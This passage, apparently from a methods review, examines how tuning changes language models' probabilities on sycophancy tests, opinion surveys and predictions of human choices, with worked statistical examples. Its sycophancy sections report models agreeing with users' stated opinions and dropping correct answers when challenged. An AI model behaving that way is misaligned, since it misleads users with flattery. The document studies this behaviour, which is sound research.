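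Nostalgebraist first ran a few hundred of the NLP items on OpenAI's models and averaged the probability of the answer that agreed with the user. The base model davinci averaged 0.49, while the tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 averaged 0.95 and 0.93. A cleaner rerun in 2023 gave 0.54 for both davinci and davinci-002, a newer base model.

These two tuned models came from code-davinci-002, so davinci is the wrong baseline for them, as it was in the dispute over mode collapse. Code-davinci-002 averaged 0.57, so the increase with tuning was somewhat smaller than the comparison with davinci suggests, but still large. Tuning did not always produce a large increase. Text-davinci-001 averaged only 0.60, although OpenAI listed the same type of tuning for it as for text-davinci-002. Nostalgebraist suspected that the two had learned from different human feedback.

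### Average probability and majority share

One of the 2022 paper's authors suggested that the two studies' results might differ because they used different statistics. Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies, so a base model might give the agreeing answer only slightly more than half of the probability, but on almost every item. The agreeing answer's average probability would then be just above 50%, and the share of items on which it got more than half of the probability would be close to 100%.

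A model's bias towards one letter complicates this. Suppose the biography adds d nats to the log-odds of the agreeing answer, and the bias adds c nats to the log-odds of the letter A in every question. If the agreeing answer is A in half of the items, its log-odds are d + c in those items and d − c in the others. The table shows the two statistics for four invented models.

| | Effect of biography (d) | Preference for A (c) | Average probability of agreeing | Share of items where agreeing wins |
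|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 52.5% | 100% |
| Base model 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 52.0% | 50% |
| Base model 3 | 1 | 3 | 55.1% | 50% |
| Tuned model | 3 | 0 | 95.3% | 100% |

Base model 1 is as sycophantic as the tuned model when measured by majority share, although the biography moves the tuned model's log-odds 30 times as far. A researcher who reported only majority share would conclude that tuning had changed nothing. Base models 1 and 2 respond equally to the biography, but one has a majority share of 100% and the other 50%.

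Nostalgebraist then calculated the majority share, which was very similar to the averages. The choice of statistic therefore does not explain the disagreement, and OpenAI's base models did not behave like base model 1. They could still have behaved like base model 3, for which both statistics are near 50% even though the biography multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.7. Averaging the log-odds over both option orders would reveal such an effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) scores the philosophy items this way because one of its tuned models, Gemma 2, had a 93% bias towards option A.

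### Missing probabilities

OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, and for text-davinci-003 the disagreeing letter was often not among them. No other model in the comparison had this problem. When the letter was missing, nostalgebraist scored the item as 1 or 0 depending on the top token.

When one of the two answer letters is missing from the list of the five most likely tokens, the average probability changes little. If the agreeing letter has 97% and the fifth token has 0.3%, the missing letter can have at most 0.3%, so the agreeing letter's share of the two is between 99.7% and 100%. The majority share is not affected. The log-odds are at least ln(97/0.3) = 5.8 nats but have no upper limit, so an experimenter can't average them. Leaving such items out would be worse, because they are the ones on which the model agrees most strongly. If fewer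 than half of the items are affected, the experimenter can still use the median log-odds, which doesn't depend on how extreme the missing values are.

Suppression is also harder to detect when log-probabilities are returned for only a limited number of tokens. If the disagreeing letter is missing from the returned tokens in both the treatment and control conditions, the experimenter can't tell whether its probability changed between them. The same problem arises when the letter never appears in the samples.

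### The wording and the zero-step model

Nostalgebraist's prompts originally left out the words "I believe the best answer is". Adding them raised davinci's average from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5% to 52.6%. These changes are too small and inconsistent to explain the disagreement.

Another suggestion was that the model with zero RLHF steps was not a true base model. In earlier work, Anthropic, where Perez and colleagues did the study, had trained models before RLHF to behave as if their prompt contained 14 conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, which might well have taught them to agree with people. Perez replied that the study had not used this procedure, so the zero-step model had only been through pretraining.

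The remaining explanations include differences in the pretraining data and in how each model interprets the dialogue. People mostly agree with each other on some websites and argue on others, so a base model's answer may depend on which kind of page the prompt resembles. Yao and colleagues found some evidence that such cues matter. In plain text, the base version of OLMo-2 gave more weight to the user's opinion than to a professor's. When they labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", the model gave more weight to the professor's opinion.

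### The same items on newer models

Yang and colleagues ran the full set of items on three model families with public checkpoints. The models wrote their answers, and another model judged whether each answer agreed with the user and discarded unclear ones. For 300 of the items, the researchers also read the probabilities of the two letters and rescaled them to sum to one.

| | Written agreement, base | Written agreement, final | Letter probability, base | Letter probability, final | Option mass, final |
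|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.7% | 72% | 83% | 48% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 93.5% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 93.5% | 68% | 79% | 60% |

These base models agreed with the user well over half the time, though less often than the tuned ones. This supports Perez and colleagues' claim that base models can be sycophantic, and nostalgebraist's claim that tuning makes them more so.

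For OLMo 3, the conclusion depends on the measure. Tuning raised agreement with the user by 22 percentage points in written answers but not at all in letter probabilities. The letter probabilities are not clearly the better measure here, because the conditions differed. The base models saw five worked examples and put 100% of their probability on the two answer letters. The tuned OLMo model saw no examples and put only 33% on those letters, so most of its replies would have started with something else. A fairer comparison would use the same prompt for both models and also count other ways of starting the answer.

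Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy, because models were already nearly as sycophantic after SFT as at the end of training. For OLMo 3, agreement was 79.6% after SFT, 81.8% after DPO and 93.5% after the final RL stage. They report that the SFT figure is 85% of the final one, but a model that ignored the user would score 50%, which is 53% of the final figure. Counting only agreement above 50%, the SFT model had 68% as much as the final model, and the base model had half as much. DPO still contributed little in this family, but RL with automatically checked answers contributed more than SFT. In the Tülu family, SFT added 12.7 points and DPO added 7.2.

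### How far a claim moves the answer

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on factual multiple-choice questions. They presented each question on its own and again after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". On questions that a model answered correctly, they measured two quantities in log-odds. The lead is how far the correct answer was ahead of the wrong answer named in the claim before the claim was added, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removed.

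The model switches to the answer the user names only if the claim's push toward that answer is at least as large as the original answer's lead over it. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 nat and a push of 1.5 nats, while its tuned version has a lead of 5 nats and a push of 3 nats. Only the base model changes its answer, even though the push is twice as large in the tuned model.

Real models showed a similar pattern. Tuning multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, depending on the model family and dataset. As a result, the tuned models with larger leads changed their answers less often than their base models, although they were pushed at least as much, which fits the pattern of suppression.

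Whether the user's claim has less influence on these models depends on the scale. Yao and colleagues say that a firmer model can change its answer less without giving the claim less weight, which is true in nats. But if the larger leads come from sharpening, we should divide the push by the factor by which sharpening enlarged the leads. An unchanged push then means that the claim has lost influence relative to the model's other evidence. In the Llama-3.1 family, the push stayed within the base model's range while the leads grew, so the corrected effect would be smaller after tuning.

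Some of the push toward an option comes from mentioning it rather than from agreement with the user. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, but it produced at least half as large a push as a professor's statement that the answer was B. The user's opinion added about 1 nat to the effect of mentioning the letter in the base models, and 2 to 4 nats in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A test of sycophancy therefore needs a control that names the same option without recommending it.

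The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released tuned models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. This behaviour was already present after SFT. The comparison covers only three base models because OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

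*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tuning is largely responsible for susceptibility to biasing cues, because base models generally give way to them much less. The cues include a casual hint and a false earlier answer by the assistant, the second of which is closer to a conversation. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the cause may differ between these cases, because responding to a claim in the prompt begins in pretraining, whereas giving way to a bare objection mostly comes from tuning.

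### Attention heads before and after tuning

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry a stated opinion. They studied attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. To compare its base and tuned versions, they inserted "The answer is (B)." before the model's own answer, where B was a wrong option. They avoided "I believe" because a base model may not connect "I" to a particular speaker. They used the same wording for both models but applied the chat template only to the tuned one.

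They ran each question with and without the false claim. They then repeated the run with the claim, replacing one head's output with its output from the run without the claim. If Δ is the log-odds of the original answer against the claimed one, the head's effect is

(Δ with the head replaced − Δ with the claim) / (Δ without the claim − Δ with the claim)

This normalised logit difference is 0 if replacing the head changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original log-odds. Suppose Δ is +3 without the claim, −1 with it and −0.6 after the replacement. The effect is 0.4/4 = 0.1. If sharpening multiplied all three values by four, the effect would be 1.6/16, which is still 0.1. Sharpening the final log-odds therefore can't explain a difference between the models on this measure.

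The heads in later layers retrieve the answer. To isolate their role, the researchers swapped the letters of two options instead of stating an opinion. These heads had almost the same effects in the base and tuned models. A line predicting the tuned effects from the base effects had a slope of 1.01, and the average effect of the ten strongest heads was 0.118 in one model and 0.117 in the other.

The heads in earlier layers carry the opinion. Seven of the ten strongest were the same in both models, so tuning did not create this mechanism from nothing. But the slope was 1.33, and the tuned model's ten strongest heads averaged 0.116, up from 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Selecting heads by their strength after tuning exaggerates the increase somewhat, although the same selection produced no increase in the later heads.

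Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning amplified the components that carry an opinion. However, their measure gives each head's share of the claim's total effect, not the size of that effect. A head's share could double even if the claim's effect on the answer did not grow. This may have happened in Llama-3.1, where Yao and colleagues found that claims had a similar effect before and after tuning, though with different prompts. Amplification inside the network therefore does not by itself show that the model has become more sycophantic.

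The design also could not detect suppression, because it kept only questions on which the claim changed the model's answer. Applying the same method to questions on which only the base model changes its answer would help show whether tuning suppresses the effect or removes it. If the early heads still respond to the claim in the tuned model, the effect is suppressed. If they no longer respond, tuning may have removed it, unless other heads have taken over their role.

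For a bare objection, only four of the tuned model's ten strongest early heads were the same as for a stated opinion, and several of the others appeared to suppress the original correct answer. Chen and colleagues did not look for these heads in the base model. If the heads have no effect there, that would support the view that tuning introduced this form of sycophancy. If they already have a weak effect, tuning amplified it, and the base models kept their answers only because the effect was too small to change them.

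## Answering opinion surveys

In an experiment with two conditions, a constant preference for an answer letter cancels out of the log-odds effect. Many studies of opinion surveys have no second condition and compare a model's answers directly with those of a population, so they count a tendency to choose "A" as part of the model's opinion.

### From letter probabilities to opinions

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that most later studies use. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They gave a model each question with lettered options and read the log-probability of each letter as the next token. They left out the refusal option, rescaled the other letters' probabilities to sum to one, and treated the result as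 the model's opinion distribution.

The average option mass was at least 30%, and notably higher in the tuned models. For some base models, the rescaled distribution may therefore cover less than half of the probability.

To compare a model with a group of people, the researchers placed the answers at 1, 2, 3 and so on along the scale and calculated the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the probability by three steps, for example, counts as 0.3. With N options, the alignment score for a question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where 1 is a perfect match.

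The study covered nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers best matched those of moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, while the answers of OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. OpenAI's tuned models also scored lower overall. For political moderates, for example, davinci scored 0.792 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.705, although davinci is not the base model of text-davinci-003.

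Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared it with sharpened human answers, adjusted so that nearly everyone in a group gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. Its low scores for similarity to human answers therefore came at least partly from putting nearly all the probability on one option, and don't show that it favoured answers nobody gives.

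The base models' high scores are also hard to take at face value. Ada, with 350 million parameters, scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter davinci for every ideological and income group, but the much smaller model is unlikely to have learned more about American opinion. Davinci's scores for the five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal, ranged only from 0.768 to 0.792.

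Santurkar and colleagues repeated the analysis with each question's options in one random order, and the overall pattern held. Nearly even distributions would also pass this check, because shuffling their probabilities among the options changes them little.

### Census questions in every order

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) used the same method to ask 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and income, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

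They measured the spread of the answers with normalised entropy, which is the entropy divided by its largest possible value and equals 1 for an even split. Among people, normalised entropy varies greatly between questions. Answers about sex are split almost evenly, whereas most people say "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. A given base model had nearly the same entropy on both questions. Entropy depended much more on the size of the model than on the question.

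The researchers then presented each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders if there were too many, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responds only to the answers' content would choose each letter equally often on average. The researchers defined A-bias as the average probability of "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. If a model gives "A" an average probability of 80% when there are two options, its A-bias is 30 percentage points.

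All 43 models had a substantial bias towards answer A, about as strong in tuned models as in base models. Models with up to a few billion parameters were particularly biased and tended to give the same letter every time. GPT-2 would seem to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population depending on which answer came first. Similarly, text-davinci-003's political label depended on the order of the options in Park and colleagues' study.

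Because "A" always came first, this experiment could not separate a bias towards the letter from a bias towards the position. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters as well, they found both biases, and the letter bias was usually stronger in small models. Replacing "B" with "I" made small models favour "I", which suggests that they favour characters that often begin an English sentence. Labels such as "R", "S" and "N" somewhat reduced the letter bias but increased the position bias, so changing the labels doesn't solve the problem.

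The base models' answers, averaged over the orders, had a normalised entropy of about 1 regardless of the question or model size. The tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question, but their answers were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

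Averaging over answer orders removes the advantage of a letter, but the result depends on whether one averages probabilities or log-odds. Suppose a model's log-odds favour "No" by 1.5 nats on the question about giving birth, and the letter "A" adds 3 nats to whichever answer it labels. When "Yes" is option A, its log-odds are −1.5 + 3 = +1.5, a probability of 82%. When "Yes" is option B, its log-odds are −1.5 − 3 = −4.5, a probability of 1%. The average of the two probabilities is 41%, which looks almost undecided. The average of the log-odds is −1.5, which matches the model's original preference and corresponds to a probability of 18%.

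| Preference for "No" (nats) | Preference for "A" (nats) | "Yes" as option A | "Yes" as option B | Average probability of "Yes" | "Yes" from average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 82% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 21% | 15% | 18% | 18% |

The average probability accurately predicts how often the model would answer "Yes" if an experimenter shuffled the options before each call, but it is a poor estimate of the preference behind the answers when the letter bias is strong. In the second row, the normalised entropy is 0.98 with averaged probabilities and 0.68 with averaged log-odds. With more than two options, the equivalent is to average each answer's log-probability over the orders and then rescale.

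Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged probabilities. For small models that nearly always choose "A", this would give an almost uniform distribution even if the models moderately preferred some answers to others, so the result is weak evidence that they had no preference. This objection matters less for the larger base models, whose answers were often close to uniform before averaging.

### Why an even spread resembles some groups

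A model that spreads its probability almost evenly will look similar to any group whose opinions are evenly divided. The table gives alignment scores for two invented models on a question with four options. Both models rank the first option highest.

| | Evenly divided group (30%, 25%, 25%, 20%) | Group favouring the first option (45%, 30%, 15%, 10%) | Group favouring the last option (10%, 15%, 30%, 45%) |
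|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse model (28%, 25%, 24%, 23%) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Concentrated model (97%, 1%, 1%, 1%) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The diffuse model scores 0.83 with one group and 0.77 with another that holds the opposite view. The concentrated model scores only 0.72 with the first group, although it puts almost all its probability on that group's most common answer. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model represents a group's opinion.

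Real surveys show the same pattern. For the census questions, Pew's surveys and two sets of international surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models matched a group better the closer its answers were to an even split. In the Pew data, moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes are closest to an even split within their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had described as poorly represented, are furthest from it within theirs. The base models' apparent sympathies may therefore depend on how evenly each group's answers are split, and very little on the training data.

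Sharpening alone could similarly explain the apparent shift towards other groups after tuning. In the table, the diffuse model best matches the evenly divided group and the concentrated model best matches the group that favours the first option, although both models rank the same answer first. This explanation is less certain for real tuned models. Before averaging over orders, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the pattern on the Pew questions, so their answers may have reflected something more specific, or a different bias.

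### Changing the wording

Comparing a model's answers directly with a population's involves only one condition, and rewording the questions adds a second. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, rewrote Pew questions in five ways known to affect people's answers. They tested nine models, including three Llama 2 base models and the chat version of each, which Meta had tuned with SFT and RLHF.

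The researchers told each model to answer with a letter, then sampled one token at T = 1 until they had 50 valid answers per question. They measured the effect as the difference between two wordings in how often the model chose particular options, averaged over questions. They calculated this from the sampled answers and did not use the models' probabilities. They define the effect as a difference in counts, but some published values exceed 50, the largest difference possible with 50 answers, so the values must be percentage points. Because the researchers discarded invalid replies, the rates don't measure option mass.

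In the table, positive numbers are effects in the same direction as in people, and those in brackets are not statistically significant.

| | 7B base | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a suggestion in the question | 1.9 | (1.1) | −11.9 | (1.9) | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| Saying "not allowed" more readily than "forbidden" | −60.4 | (−7.1) | −55.1 | (−7.3) | −42.2 | (4.0) |
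| Preferring options near the top of the list | 24.9 | −9.8 | 45.8 | −9.3 | 5.1 | (−0.5) |
| Leaving the middle option for "don't know" | 4.3 | (−1.3) | 4.1 | (−0.2) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Choosing milder answers when there is no middle option | (1.1) | 20.1 | −3.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 26.5 |

Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that models tuned with RLHF are generally less sensitive to these changes than base models, except when the middle option is removed. The largest difference is for "forbidden", but a bias towards one answer letter could explain much of it. The effect is the share of "No" answers to whether something should be allowed, minus the share of "Yes" answers to whether it should be forbidden. "Yes" was option A in both questions, so a model that always answered "A" would score −100 without responding to the wording.

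The base models' scores on this test seem to reflect a weaker form of the habit of answering "A" almost regardless of the question. The effects were largest on the questions where the base models' answers varied least, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.79, as one would expect from that habit. If so, the effects in the chat models may be small because tuning weakened a preference for "A" or "Yes", rather than because it made the models resistant to the word "forbidden". Making "No" option A in half of the questions would separate a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for the word "Yes".

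The chat models were more sensitive than the base models to misspellings, which hardly affect people's answers. Where both a base model and its chat version had a significant effect, the chat version's was larger in 23 of 29 cases. For the 7B chat model, scrambling the letters within words shifted the "forbidden" measure by 24.6 points, while changing the wording shifted it by 7.1. Concentrated answers can also inflate such differences in rates. Llama 2's weights are public, so a researcher could measure the log-odds for both wordings in both option orders and check whether the chat models' preferences moved further than the base models'.

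### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey participants. They prompt a model to answer as a described person, then combine the answers of many such personas. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o, which always answered "A" when asked for a 70/30 split. They used 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales and 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and political party.

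Five of the personas were each asked 20 of the questions 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the persona gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. The average entropy was 0.145 nats, or 9% of the maximum for five answers. Each persona stands for everyone who shares its six characteristics, and those people disagree with each other, so its answers should vary even though a single person might repeat the same answer.

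Combining one answer from each of the 100 personas gave distributions with an average total variation (TV) distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. When GPT-4o instead stated the percentages for the whole population in a single reply, without personas, the distance was 0.22. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question did not improve the combined answers, which had a distance of 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the combined answers.

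Part of this advantage could come from spreading the answers out. Suppose 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of people choose the five answers. A model that always gave the most common answer would have a TV distance of 0.60, while one that split its answers evenly, whatever the question, would have a distance of 0.25. A distance of 0.22 is therefore hard to interpret without the distance for an even split on the same questions.

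The same caution applies to the researchers' method for studies that need separate respondents. The method varies the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the place of the persona in the prompt from call to call. It reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. In a test on 13 of the questions, varying only the order of the options produced 60% of the full method's improvement, and random changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words produced 13%.

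Shuffling the options moved the base models in the census study towards an even split, so Jang and colleagues checked whether the answers in their own study were also just flattening out. On 25 questions, they compared the gap between Democratic and Republican personas with the gap between real Democrats and Republicans. The correlation between the two gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions where the persona gap had the right sign rose from 64% to 76%. Flattening alone would have shrunk the gaps between the parties without making them more accurate, so at least some of the added variation reflected real differences.

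### Comparing models with an even split

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave four base models OpinionQA questions with a description of a group. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters and the group's actual answers. A baseline that gave every answer equal probability had an average distance of 0.178, and the distance between repeated samples of real people was 0.031. With the best prompt format for each model, Llama-2-7B scored 0.173, only slightly better than the baseline, and Llama-3-70B scored 0.138. When the prompt told Llama-3-70B to answer as if it belonged to the group, its distance was 0.209, worse than the baseline.

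They then trained the models on 3,229 other Pew questions, using answers from 22 groups. The training target was the whole distribution of a group's answers, so putting nearly all the probability on the most common answer increased the loss. Distances fell to between 0.094 and 0.106. So tuning doesn't have to make letter probabilities match human answers less closely, and the outcome depends on what the training rewards. The researchers started from base models because earlier work had found that these predict opinions better than instruction-tuned models.

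The choice of measure could also reverse a ranking in this study. A method that combined several specialised models through a tuned one misidentified the most common answer on 55.6% of questions, compared with 72.7% for ordinary prompting. Yet its distance from the full distribution was 0.285, far worse than that of an even split.

Suh and colleagues also varied the level of education in the prompt to test whether the models used the description of the group. Among people, groups with similar levels of education give similar answers. The predictions of the base version of Llama-2-7B showed no such pattern, so their distance from any one group's answers gave little information about that group. After training, the pattern appeared, even for four levels of education that were not in the training data. This pattern is better evidence that the model represents opinions than a close match to one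 group would be, because a model that gives the same even distribution for every group could not produce it.

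## Predicting what people choose in experiments

Psychology experiments record each participant's choices, so a researcher can give a language model the text of an experiment up to a choice and read the probability it assigns to what the participant chose. The two largest comparisons of base and tuned models use this method, and both found that base models usually predict people better. But they score the predictions differently, and neither score directly measures whether a particular effect persists after tuning.

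### The likelihood of human responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one transcript, the participant sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses E if the word exists and R if it doesn't. The model has to predict each key press from the instructions, the strings shown so far and the participant's earlier answers.

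The score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the log-probability of the response the person gave, averaged over responses. A lower NLL means better predictions. For each experiment, the researchers expressed the difference in NLL between a base model and its tuned version as Cohen's d, then averaged over experiments. Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, tuning worsened predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. The differences are small, but the base model predicted better in almost every comparison.

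The gap was larger in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models' predictions improved. It also varied by subject, averaging 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language tasks, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*.

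Tuning can also improve the predictions. Centaur, a Llama model tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of such transcripts, predicted people's choices better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen in training.

The main comparison used the same plain transcripts for base and tuned models. Adding the chat template made the instruction-tuned models' predictions worse in all three families, so the missing template does not explain their disadvantage.

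### Why sharpening can worsen the score

Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B. A model that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has an expected NLL of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats

while one that gives them 99% and 1% has an expected NLL of

−0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 = 1.39 nats

Both models have the same top choice. Nearly all of the second model's score comes from the 30% of people who chose B, each of whom adds a loss of 4.6 nats. A model that always predicts 50/50 scores 0.69, and one that gets the majority wrong by predicting 30/70 scores 0.95. Both do better than the second model, which is right about the majority but gives it far too high a probability.

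The expected NLL is the entropy of people's choices plus the KL divergence of the model's distribution from theirs, which here is 0.61 + 0.78. Sharpening lowers the NLL if the base model spreads its probability too widely. If the base model assigns 55/45, its NLL is 0.66, and multiplying its log-odds by 4.2 would give 70/30 and the lowest possible NLL, 0.61. So we expect sharpening to help where people mostly agree and to hurt where they are divided.

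*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in 13 pairs of models on questions from 20 datasets, including risky choices and moral dilemmas. Its score is 100 for a perfect match with people's answers and 0 for a prediction as inaccurate as an even split. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, and lowered it where their answers were spread more evenly, with a normalised entropy above about 0.8. The paper estimates that the loss of entropy in the models' predictions lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while other changes raised them by 6.46.

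However, they read the base models' token probabilities and asked the tuned models to state percentages. Tuned models often describe a distribution much better than they sample from it, so part of the 6.46 points may come from the difference in method. The result is more useful for choosing a tool to simulate people than for learning how tuning changed the probabilities.

The formula for tuning under a KL penalty gives another reason why NLL should rise. If a model's probabilities already match people's choices, any reward that differs between the answers moves the probabilities away from that match. If 70% of people choose A, raising the model's log-odds of A by 1 nat adds 0.09 to the NLL, and lowering them by 1 nat adds 0.12.

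In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and StackExchange, varying only the weights given to the answers. Compared with equal weights, favouring popular answers raised the NLL of unseen human answers, and so did favouring unpopular ones equally strongly. Assigning the same weights at random also raised it in all 40 trials, by at least as much as weighting by the real votes did. A higher NLL therefore shows that a model has moved away from the human distribution, but not which tendency it has lost.

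Yuan and colleagues also found that NLL and generated text can give conflicting results. DPO on pairs of human answers raised the NLL in every setting. But when applied to ordinary tuned models, it moved the generated answers closer to people's in three of four settings.

Option mass also affects NLL, because the method Binz and colleagues describe does not rescale the probabilities over the allowed responses. If a model puts only half of its probability on E and R together, its NLL rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even if its ratio of E to R is perfect.

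### Accuracy and the missing temperature refit

Binz and colleagues considered whether their tuned models were simply more deterministic. They argue that this would leave the models' top choices unchanged, so accuracy, the share of responses that match the model's top choice, would not fall. On a subset of experiments with discrete choices, however, the tuned models were less accurate in all three families. Binz and colleagues conclude that determinism cannot be the only cause.

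That conclusion is sound, but the check doesn't separate the rise in NLL caused by sharpening from the rise caused by changed rankings. It also covers only discrete choices, whereas Psych-201 includes open tasks such as free word association, where a model that concentrates its probability on a few answers could miss many of the words people give. The reported accuracies also leave out the older Qwen generations, so the gap could still be widening largely because newer models are sharper.

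Accuracy can also fall while an effect stays the same size. Suppose people choose a gamble 40% of the time under a gain wording and 60% under a loss wording, and a base model matches both rates. Its top choice is correct 60% of the time. If tuning lowers the log-odds of the gamble by 2 nats under both wordings, the sure option becomes the top choice under both, and accuracy falls to 50%. The framing effect, measured as the difference in log-odds between the two wordings, is still 0.81 nats.

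Refitting the temperature would help to separate these causes. The researcher would choose the temperature that gives each model the lowest NLL on some participants, then compare the models on the others. Any gap that disappeared would be due to overall scale. Temperature scaling largely corrected the overconfidence of several tuned models discussed earlier. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports fitting temperatures directly to people's answers to test questions. Larger models tended to put almost all their probability on one option and needed higher temperatures.

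The supplement to Binz and colleagues' paper reports the accuracy check and the chat-template check, but no temperature refit. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature can only flatten or sharpen existing preferences, so a refit would not have corrected every error. In the example with the 2-nat shift, the best temperature would lower the NLL from 1.10 to about 0.69, but only by making the predictions almost even. Fitting a constant as well as a temperature would return the NLL to the base model's 0.67.

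### Correlation in repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide some money. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller's description of a product. The other games are a price negotiation and two simple games of cooperation and coordination. All the people played against language models, though none knew this for certain.

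The prompt gives the rules, the participant's role and the history of the game, then starts a structured record so that the next token should be the decision. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the possible decisions to sum to one. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the predicted probability of accepting and what people did, coded as 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing (or the equivalent in each game). Base models had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and tuned models in 22.

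| | Base wins | Tuned wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |

These counts exclude more than half of the 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues kept a comparison only if both models had an average option mass of at least 80% in the game and at least one of the two correlations reached 0.3. With neither filter, base models won 380 to 100, and with only the option-mass filter they won 284 to 50. Base models therefore have the advantage even without the filters, which raise their ratio of wins to losses from 3.8 to 9.7.

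The option-mass filter affects some games and models much more than others. In the persuasion game, nearly all the tuned Gemma models put almost none of their probability on the listed decisions, so the filter removed their pairs. Replacing the structured ending with a looser one such as "Answer:" cut the base models' option mass from about 90% to below 10%.

In the main comparison, each model had its usual prompt format, so the format could have caused the difference. To check, the researchers tested both types of model with both formats. Base models won 5.0 to 1 when both got the plain prompt and 5.3 to 1 when both got the tuned model's chat template. These ratios are lower than the 9.7 to 1 in the main comparison, so format may account for some of the advantage, but it did not change which type of model won. In Gupta and colleagues' study of misleading cues, by contrast, changing the format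 reversed some of the differences between base and tuned models.

The number of wins exaggerates the amount of independent evidence, because 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and some pairs share a base model. It also counts narrow and wide wins equally. In some games, the correlations differ substantially. In bargaining, the median gap was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the repeated matrix games, the corresponding gaps were only 0.04 and 0.11.

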